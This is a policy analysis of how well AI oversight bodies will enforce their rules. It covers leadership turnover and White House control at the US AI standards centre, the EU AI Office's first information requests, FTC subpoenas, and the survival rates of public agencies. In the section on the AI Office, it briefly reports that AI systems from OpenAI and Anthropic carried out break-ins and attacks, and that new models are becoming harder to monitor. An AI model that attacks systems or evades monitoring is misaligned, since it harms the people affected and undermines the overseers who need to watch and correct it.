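Independence matters to a forecast only if it improves enforcement. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* tests whether it does so at competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, using annual ratings from one to five stars for 2005 to 2014. The Global Competition Review, a trade publication, based the ratings on a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and on its editors' analysis.

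An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 percent chance of receiving four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for formal independence raised the chance to just over 40 percent. Stronger legal powers had a similar effect, and both effects were larger than that of adding 100 staff. This seems to conflict with Jackson and Roe's finding that resources matter more than formal powers, but the competition study counted only four basic powers, such as opening an investigation and imposing a fine. A regulator without those powers can do little with extra money.

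The ratings may partly reflect an authority's fame, because they depend on the opinions of specialists, and only about one in seven answered the survey. There are also exceptions, such as Germany's Federal Cartel Office, which rose to five stars despite well below average formal independence. Mexico's competition authority had the highest formal independence of all after a 2013 reform but kept a rating of three.

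### When a long tenure means obedience

Turnover may be low because politicians respect the head's independence, or because the head does what they want and gives them no reason to look for a replacement. Hanretty and Koop assumed that low turnover was a sign of independence and checked this against the 26 heads who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen had led regulators with a political vulnerability of zero, which they took as evidence against subservience. They looked into the careers of the other eight, including Gordon Borrie, who ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, many of them under Conservative governments, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

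The biographies are more convincing than the scores of zero. A regulator can score zero because its head adapts to whichever party is in power, and some scored zero only because there had been few changes of government. The measures can therefore identify some regulators under political pressure, but not those that gave in before anyone applied pressure.

High turnover is ambiguous too. AI companies pay far more than governments do, so the head of an AI oversight body may leave without political pressure. The circumstances of a departure are better evidence of political control than its date. Portugal's government chose not to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. His successors could see that bringing such cases might lose them the job. The best sign of actual independence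 is a head who decides an important case against the government's wishes and keeps the job.

### The American centre's directors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how far a young body's leadership record can inform a forecast. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took the post in February 2024 and negotiated the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she was leaving on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In June, NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the institute, described plans to turn it into CAISI, which would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

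It is unclear who led the centre for much of the following year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he lost the post almost at once. Accounts differ on what happened. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department switched to another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being onboarded. ABC News reports that the government hired and then fired Burns within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says he lost the post because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

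If that is correct, the White House intervened directly in the choice of director. It might defend the decision as a precaution against conflicts of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models. But a ban on people from leading labs would exclude many of the few qualified candidates.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported Fall's resignation after about three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carried the Commerce Department's confirmation on 20 July. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) cites a department official who indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. The official gave this explanation only after Fall resigned, so it deserves some caution, but if true it makes the departure less alarming.

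Arvind Raman then became acting director of the centre. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as NIST director two weeks earlier, so he held both posts. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head of the centre within weeks, but it still had none on 8 November.

### What the turnover rate can show

The centre's turnover rate depends on who counts as a head.

| Heads counted | Average tenure | Turnover rate |
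|---|---|---|
| Kelly (12 months) and Fall (3 months) | 0.63 years | 1.6 |
| Kelly, Burns (assumed 5 days) and Fall | 0.42 years | 2.4 |
| Kelly, Fall and Raman (until 8 November 2026) | 0.52 years | 1.9 |
| Kelly, a hypothetical acting head for the 14-month gap, and Fall | 0.81 years | 1.2 |

Even the lowest figure is well above 0.73, the highest in Hanretty and Koop's sample. The centre's political vulnerability is 100 percent because it has been through one change of government and its director left within six months.

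These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. The centre is under three years old, so no director could have completed a five-year term, and the average can include only short tenures. Hanretty and Koop could usually follow a regulator from its founding, in some cases over several decades. They also studied regulators that do not answer to a minister, but the centre is part of a department, where a new president normally replaces many senior officials.

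The centre's turnover could be due to chance. If its directors left at the average European rate of 0.19 a year, the expected number of departures over the two years and nine months from February 2024 to November 2026 would be 0.19 × 2.75, or about 0.52. If departures occur at random, the chance of two or more is then about 10 percent. Among ten such bodies, the chance that at least one would have a record this bad is 64 percent. Since the centre attracts attention partly because of its troubles, a forecaster should be wary of treating it as a random example.

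The reported reason for Burns's removal is more informative than the rate, because it concerns political control directly. The turnover rate still matters for practical reasons. If heads leave at a constant rate, the chance that the same person stays for n years is

P = e^(−turnover rate × n)

At an annual turnover rate of 0.19, a head has a 68 percent chance of seeing a two-year case through, compared with 9 percent at a rate of 1.2. The centre brings no cases, but it must maintain voluntary agreements with companies, and each new director has to rebuild those relationships.

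### Empty posts and acting heads

The top post can also stay empty after a head leaves. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell argued in *Vacant Offices* (2009) that long vacancies at the top of American agencies encourage inaction, confuse career staff and make the agencies less accountable. An acting head can sign documents and approve budgets but may hesitate to begin a project that a successor could cancel. A company facing an unwelcome request therefore has reason to wait and see who comes next.

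Christina Kinane, a political scientist, argued in *Control without Confirmation* (2021) that presidents use vacancies strategically. They may leave a post empty to hold back an agency whose work they do not value, or install an acting official to pursue their priorities without the Senate's approval. A long vacancy may therefore be a symptom of low political support as well as a cause of poor performance, and it is hard to separate the two. For example, America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated one in November 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. But CISA had also lost staff to workforce cuts, so nobody could attribute any decline in its work to the vacancy alone.

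Both the AI centre and its parent agency, NIST, have had leadership vacancies. Axios (2025) reported in February that NIST had only an acting director, who could serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, and that Trump had not nominated anyone. NIST did not get a confirmed director until the summer of 2026, so for well over a year whoever ran the centre answered to an agency without a permanent head.

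Raman's appointment fixed the problem at NIST but gave the centre a part-time leader. The centre has perhaps a 60 percent chance of having a permanent director by the end of June 2027. Officials were already considering candidates in July 2026, which is encouraging, but they missed their own timetable by months. The job may also be hard to fill after two people lost or left it in one spring and summer, particularly if experience at a leading lab can count against a candidate.

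### Reporting to the White House

By autumn 2026, it was also unclear who controlled the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

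White House involvement may have started much earlier. According to the same report, six months before, around the time Burns lost the directorship, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly. If they accepted, Fall may never have had full control of it.

In November, an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The informality is a concern because, without a statute or published order, outsiders and perhaps the staff have to guess whether the White House can delay a test or change a finding.

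Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, so the October plan cannot have caused the silence, though earlier White House involvement might have. More ordinary problems could also explain it, such as the loss of staff and two changes of leadership within months. The centre's November draft on measuring uplift does little to settle the question, because guidance on how to run a test is much less likely to embarrass a company than the results for a named model.

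The new chain of command also changed within six weeks of the report about the planned move, when Cairncross, one of the two officials who were to supervise the centre's staff, left. In November, Trump chose Kirsten Davies to replace him. EconoTimes' *Trump Selects Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026) noted that the White House gave no reason for his departure. Jay Clayton is leading the office until the Senate confirms Davies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Clayton was already running the country's intelligence agencies and coordinating its AI policy.

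Even so, closeness to the president could plausibly bring the centre prominence and money, as some observers hope. In September the White House persuaded leading labs to withhold new models from British testers, which a small unit in the Commerce Department could hardly have done. If the White House used the same influence to help the centre, the centre might get earlier access to models and a larger budget.

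Close ties to politicians can also protect an oversight body from industry influence. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that a regulator under tight political control should be more independent of the companies it regulates, because it cannot answer to both. This protection fails when the politicians themselves want to spare the companies. Trump has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

A president who loses interest in AI safety, or falls out with the officials responsible for it, could also quickly end the centre's access and influence without any vote in Congress. More money and earlier access to models would show that the centre had gained resources, but would be little evidence of its independence. Better evidence would be the director staying in post after the centre published an evaluation that found serious faults in a model from a company the president favours.

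## The first uses of power as a signal

Statutes, budgets and leadership records are indirect evidence of whether an oversight body will enforce its rules. Once its powers take effect, a forecaster can also look at how it uses them. The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by 6 December it had sent dozens of requests for information but had not opened a formal case. Whether this is a slow start depends on how quickly comparable enforcers moved, and whether it matters for a forecast depends on how well those enforcers' first steps predicted their later ones.

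### Why early action might predict later action

A regulator that acts early shows that its leaders are willing to start a dispute, which outsiders could only guess before. Its staff also get practice in deciding how to word a demand for documents, how long to give the company and how to protect trade secrets, and they can reuse those decisions in later cases. Early action also changes what companies expect. A compliance manager at an AI lab will find it easier to get money for safety testing if a competitor has just received a letter from EU regulators.

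Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that what the Office does in its first few months, six at most, will probably shape enforcement long afterwards. SaferAI and other groups had urged the Commission in July to use its new powers early. In May, Christoph had suggested a more specific test, which was whether the Office would start around 2 August by questioning all the companies that had signed the code of practice, or wait for something to go wrong.

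But a quiet first year could also mean that officials are building a case. They have to gather evidence and hear the company's defence, and a regulator that rushes may lose on appeal. On 26 November 2025, more than two years after the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to bind the largest platforms, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) noted that the Commission had yet to impose any sanctions, but the Commission issued its first fine nine days later.

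The steps before a fine can help distinguish these explanations. Officials who are building a case ask follow-up questions, order companies to keep evidence and publish preliminary findings. If an office sends one round of letters and then does nothing for a year, it probably lacks the staff or the will to go further.

### How long the platform laws took

The best comparisons are the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how "gatekeepers" such as Apple and Google treat their customers and competitors. The Commission itself enforces both laws against the largest companies, as it enforces the AI Act's rules for model providers.

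| Step | DSA | DMA | AI Act (model providers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have to comply and the Commission can enforce | 25 August 2023 | 7 March 2024 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal case | 18 December 2023 (115 days) | 25 March 2024 (18 days) | None by 6 December 2026 (126 days) |
| First fine | 5 December 2025 (27 months) | 23 April 2025 (13.5 months) | None |

The dates of the DSA cases and fines come from the European Commission's public enforcement log. For the DMA, the compliance deadline comes from TelecomTV's *Commission opens non-compliance investigations against Alphabet, Apple and Meta*, and the date of the first cases comes from the European Commission's press release of the same title (2024). Munch (2025) reports in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* that the first DMA fines were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

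The DMA was probably faster because its rules are more concrete. Apple, for example, has to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and officials can check fairly easily whether it does. The DSA asks platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so the Commission has to show that a company's assessment was inadequate. *The Commission takes the lead*, a review by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, says the evidence against the marketplace Temu included a mystery shopping exercise in which many chargers and baby toys turned out to be dangerous. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models also concern systemic risk, so the DSA is a closer match than the DMA.

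The Commission's first DSA fine was €120 million against X, for breaches that were relatively easy to prove: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and too little data for researchers. The first AI Act fine might similarly be for a missing document, such as the summary of training data that providers have to publish. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quoted an official in March who said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through this summary.

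The first five fines under the DSA and DMA came between 13 and 28 months after the Commission opened the cases. The time was 13 months for Apple and Meta, 19 for Temu, almost 24 for X and 28 for AliExpress. The Commission opened eight DSA cases by the end of 2024, counting cases against several services of one company as one, and five DMA cases in March 2024. Only four of these 13 cases, or 31 percent, led to a fine within two years.

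A binding result can come much sooner than a fine. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding on 5 August. The Commission reached stage 5 under the DSA in less than a year, 16 months before its first fine.

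### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office had more time to prepare than the teams enforcing the platform laws. Model providers had to comply from August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish them (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). On 31 July 2026, officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That day the Commission published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), for companies that build products on other companies' models. This channel and the whistleblower channel give the Office evidence that it does not have to gather on its own.

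The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some accounts give the date as 1 September, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

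Only some of these companies had to answer questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In the other, it asked selected developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and whether they follow the evaluators' advice. The Commission left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

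The Office did roughly what Christoph had hoped for. It took 22 days to send its first requests, compared with 48 under the DSA, and it questioned a large part of the industry without first finding a breach.

The Commission's questions then became more specific. In early October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Commission acted after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November, Uuk described further questions about the number of incidents, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

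Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some news reports in October had already called this an investigation, so a forecasting question about whether an investigation will open should specify formal proceedings.

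The Commission's DSA log suggests that the Office is not unusually slow. By the end of 2024, 23 platforms and search engines had received at least one request for information. By 6 November 2026, 12 of them had faced a formal case and three had been fined. For those 12, the median time from the first request to the formal case was about nine months, and the shortest was 67 days. On 6 December, only about 58 days had passed since the reports of the October requests. The 126 days in the table make the Office look slower because they include the time before officials asked about the incidents.

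### Whether companies have to answer a "simple request"

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a technical meaning in EU competition law and under the DSA. A company can decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. Only two requests in the DSA log are marked "by decision", one to TikTok in April 2024 and one to X in January 2025. If the AI Office's letters were simple requests in this sense, companies could lawfully have ignored them and the Office would still have been at stage 3.

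The AI Act does not make this distinction. Under Article 91, as published by the European Commission, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and the procedural rules have no separate category for simple requests. The duty to answer therefore applies whatever the letter is called. Article 101 also allows fines for failing to answer, even though Article 91 only requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

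The remaining doubt is whether the letters cited Article 91 as their legal basis, as that article requires. Mätzler calls them formal requests, which suggests that they did. There is perhaps a 90 percent chance that the Office reached stage 4 on 24 August 2026. A fine for ignoring a letter would be much stronger evidence of enforcement capacity, because sending a letter is easy.

### Do the first six months set the tone?

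The platform laws are consistent with Touzet's argument. Within six months of each law's start date, the Commission had opened cases against X and TikTok under the DSA and five cases under the DMA, and it later imposed large fines under both. But the Commission enforced both laws and began fairly quickly each time. To judge how well early action predicts later enforcement, a forecaster would also need examples of regulators that started slowly and others that started quickly but then enforced less.

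Individual DSA cases also show that the first six months are not decisive. The Commission opened its case against Temu more than a year after the law's start date, yet finished it faster than its case against X. It questioned Booking.com in January 2024 and again in September 2025, but opened a case only in October 2026, more than two years after the first request. A formal AI Act case by 2 February 2027, six months after the Office gained its powers, should therefore raise a forecast modestly. The absence of one should lower the forecast only slightly, unless the Office has also stopped requesting information.

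Earlier cases took 13 to 28 months, so if the Commission opens a case in January 2027 and it ends in a fine, the fine would come between February 2028 and May 2029. The chance that at least one case opens by the end of March is perhaps 80 percent. With a 31 percent chance of a fine within two years in each case, two independent cases would have a 52 percent chance of producing at least one. Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would not be independent, because both would depend on whether the Act covers models in testing, so 40 percent is more reasonable. Multiplying this by the 80 percent chance that a case opens gives 32 percent, so the chance of a first fine is about 30 percent by the end of 2028 and perhaps 50 percent by the end of 2029.

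### Pressure from Washington, Parliament and the courts

The Commission imposed the first DMA fines while it was negotiating tariffs with Donald Trump (Fortune, 2025). Chan of the Associated Press wrote that the fine on X risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech. When the Commission announced an €890 million DMA fine on Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

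These threats have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, but they may have affected the timing and size of the fines. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists the three DSA fines. The two largest, €550 million and €200 million, were for AliExpress and Temu, both marketplaces with Chinese roots. The smallest was for X. The Commission opened a case against Meta within seven weeks of its case against AliExpress, but had not fined Meta under the DSA by 6 November 2026. American pressure could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of gathering evidence, since investigators can buy and test a dangerous charger more easily than they can measure a social network's effect on children. The DSA Observatory attributes the slow pace of enforcement to both legal complexity and geopolitics.

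The pressure may be weaker in the AI cases. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials hoped this would make Trump more open to a global agreement on AI. It would also be awkward for Washington to attack the EU for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents when an American agency is doing the same.

Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the open letter in which Pour Demain and others ask the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Members can question commissioners but cannot order them to open a case. In *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen (2025) told a member that the Commission was taking "swift and decisive action" under the DSA, when it had not yet fined anyone. Parliament has more influence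 through the EU budget, which will determine whether the AI Office gets its 38 extra posts.

Companies can also resist in court. Meta, TikTok and Google had filed five cases over their DSA supervision fees alone, according to Euronews (2025). AliExpress reportedly plans to appeal its fine, even though the Commission took the law's novelty into account when setting the amount, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Because the AI Act is also new, its first fine may likewise be well below the 3 percent ceiling.

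Appeals can take much longer than investigations. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €4.1 billion competition fine on Google, nearly eight years after the Commission's decision (Eunews, 2026). If the AI Office imposed a fine in mid-2028 and the appeal took as long, the Office would not reach stage 6 before 2036, though most appeals should be shorter. The DSA fines are too recent to have gone through the courts, so even the Commission's DSA team has probably not reached stage 6.

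### Enforcement by older agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, was able to question AI companies without a new AI law. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

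The FTC relies on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. Unlike the Commerce Department's testing centre, the FTC can therefore compel companies to answer questions about AI safety.

The FTC's powers fit AI safety poorly in other ways. False claims about safeguards may deceive a lab's customers, but the agency has a harder time pursuing a lab that makes no claims. It also generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive act. It usually negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. The FTC's demands for information may not result in charges either. It sent OpenAI a long list of questions in July 2023 and had announced no charges two years later.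 The agency's independence is also in doubt because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

The European Commission can also use its older powers against AI products. It opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in January 2026, six months before its AI Act powers took effect. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The designation brings additional DSA duties after four months and exposes OpenAI to fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. The team that enforces those duties has already taken several cases from a first request to a fine, which the AI Office has yet to do.

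A forecast about a new body should be separate from a forecast about whether anyone will enforce rules against AI companies. Suppose that by the end of 2028 there is a 30 percent chance that the AI Office fines a model provider and a 30 percent chance that the FTC obtains a binding order against OpenAI or Anthropic. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, before counting enforcement under the DSA or any other law.

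## How bodies gain or lose power after a crisis or a change of government

Anyone who forecasts that the AI Office will fine a company by 2029 is assuming that the Office will keep its powers, money and staff until then. Political scientists have measured how often governments close public bodies, which gives a starting estimate of the risk. But a body can also lose power without closing, or gain power when a government responds to a disaster.

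### How long public bodies last

Political scientists long believed that governments almost never close an agency. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that only 27 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973.

This method missed every agency that began and ended between the two dates. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal bodies created between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About half of them lasted 12 years or less, so Kaufman could not have counted them. Only 16 still existed in 2007.

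*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. Of 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

British bodies seem to end even faster. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) studied 723 bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and 420 of them ended.

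| Study | Bodies | Ended | Share | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies, 1923–1973 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, to 2007 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, 1946–1997 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | 58% | 7.4% |

Studies of other countries also contradict Kaufman. MacCarthaigh (2014) on Ireland and Park (2013) on South Korea each found that slightly under 40 percent of public bodies had ended, although the Irish data cover most of a century and the Korean data less than two decades.

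Part of the variation comes from what each study counts as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as ended if the government eliminated it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Greasley and Hanretty also count mergers and changes of name, because companies and the public then have to reassess what they know about the body. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, it ended by Greasley and Hanretty's definition but survived by Lewis's, because it stayed inside NIST.

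An agency's functions usually survive its abolition. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it moved the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The AI Office's powers are probably safer than the Office itself, because the AI Act gives them to the Commission, which could still fine companies if it closed the Office.

### Calculating the risk of closure

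The last column of the table shows the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body will end in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's 426 agencies existed for 6,550 years in total, so the average rate is

h = 251 / 6,550 = 0.038, or 3.8 percent a year

If the annual rate h stays constant, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. With h = 0.038, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.962¹⁰, or about 68 percent.

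Lewis found that the rate of agency closure was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who created the agency, which was the case in 46 percent of agency-years. Given an average rate of 3.8 percent a year, this implies roughly 2.9 percent a year under a president of the same party and 4.9 percent under one from a different party, or 11 and 18 percent over a four-year term. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It was about half as high for agencies created by statute as for those created by executive action.

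Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data and found that an agency's risk of closure also depended on its age, peaking five years after its creation. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is effective and loyal, and hesitate to close it before then because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. The expense would also explain their finding that governments closed fewer agencies when deficits were high.

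The party that creates a body may also abolish it. Democrats created the New Deal bodies, and Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83 percent of those that ended. This is weak evidence about which party was more eager to close them, because Democrats held the presidency until 1953, by which time many of the short-lived bodies had already ended.

British studies have reached different conclusions about whether governments target public bodies created by their predecessors. Greasley and Hanretty found no sign that governments targeted bodies created by ideologically distant predecessors, and O'Leary (2015) found that political turnover had no significant effect on the coalition government's 2010 cull of public bodies. But *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) found that ministers tended to close agencies created by previous ministers, especially those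 that attracted media attention. It also found that whether an agency had met its performance targets made no difference.

These results are compatible. A new minister from the same party may want to make visible changes even while agreeing with the old one about policy. The studies also covered different bodies. James and colleagues looked at executive agencies, which carry out work for departments, while Greasley and Hanretty excluded them.

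The type of body had a clearer effect. Greasley and Hanretty estimate that regulators faced about half the risk that bodies set up to represent particular groups did, and that bodies with executive functions faced about half the risk that advisory ones did. O'Leary found that the coalition was five times more likely to mark advisory bodies for abolition or merger than other types.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre lack most of this protection because neither is a regulator or has its own statute. The British institute has kept its funding under both Conservative and Labour governments, but the American centre is more exposed. If half of Lewis's agencies had a statutory basis, those without one would have faced a termination risk of about 5 percent a year, or 14 percent over three years. The centre will also turn five, a dangerous age for agencies, around the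 time a new president takes office in January 2029, and its small size would make it easy to close. The chance that it will end, by Lewis's definition, before 2030 is perhaps 20 percent.

### Four ways to lose power

A body loses power most visibly when it is abolished. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on science and technology since 1972. Republican leaders said the closure would save money, but according to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented the office's expansion into areas such as health care. Regulators with strong legal powers can also be abolished, as Mexico's telecoms regulator was in 2025.

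A government can also keep a body and take away some of its powers. Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares. The agency took positions on labelling that food retailers opposed. The coalition elected in 2010 reportedly considered abolishing it, but moved its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity back to ministers' departments. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to these changes.

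A government can weaken a body without passing a new law by withholding money or staff. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, is funded by the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on an annual vote. But the bureau's head has to request the money, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop the requests. The bureau almost closed before the administration suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. By late September 2026, three federal judges had ruled against the attempt, according to Berry (2026), *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

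The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the bureau's employees, and later reduced the planned cut to about two-thirds. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused in June to let the smaller cut go ahead immediately. By then the bureau had announced that it would move all staff to Washington, which was likely to make many resign, and Trump had nominated one of its critics to lead it. The statute and the courts kept the bureau open but could not make its leaders willing to enforce the law.

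Finally, legislators can postpone the rules a body is supposed to enforce without changing its powers or budget, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Studies of agency survival count only abolitions and major reorganisations, so they understate the risk that an agency will lose power. They would count the Food Standards Agency and the consumer bureau as survivors. A forecaster should check whether a body still has its staff, powers and rules, as well as whether it exists.

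### The postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people for loans. An amending law of July 2026 delayed the rules for most such systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards, guidance and other compliance tools were not ready. It also pointed out that many member states had not designated their authorities. It argued that applying the rules anyway would raise companies' costs. The proposal was part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and industry groups had lobbied for more time.

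The argument about standards is reasonable, because a company can't easily prove that a system is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. The argument about authorities creates a bad incentive, because governments missed a deadline in August 2025 and the EU then cited their lateness as a reason to postpone the rules their authorities would enforce. A finance minister who delayed funding an AI authority has so far saved money and faced few political consequences.

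The postponement also weakens an authority's argument for funding in the next budget round, because the authority will have fewer rules to enforce in 2027. The Commission took 13 to 28 months to impose its first platform fines. At that pace, an authority that opens its first high-risk case in spring 2028 would impose a fine between spring 2029 and summer 2030. Few national authorities are therefore likely to reach stage 6 on high-risk AI before the early 2030s.

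National authorities can practise on other rules first. The transparency duties took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The amending law also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Authorities that bring no cases under these rules in 2027 are unlikely to be ready for the harder ones.

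The EU may postpone the high-risk rules again, as it did with its Deforestation Regulation, which it delayed by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. But the Commission is preparing for the new date. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027.

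There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a second postponement before that date. The last one took about eight months to go from proposal to law, so a new proposal would probably appear by spring 2027. But the EU passed the first delay to its deforestation rules in under three months, so the risk will remain until the autumn.

### When disasters bring new powers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its most important powers after two medical disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid. The law did not then require companies to test medicines for safety. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

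Congress had been debating a stronger law since 1933 and passed one in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. The law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

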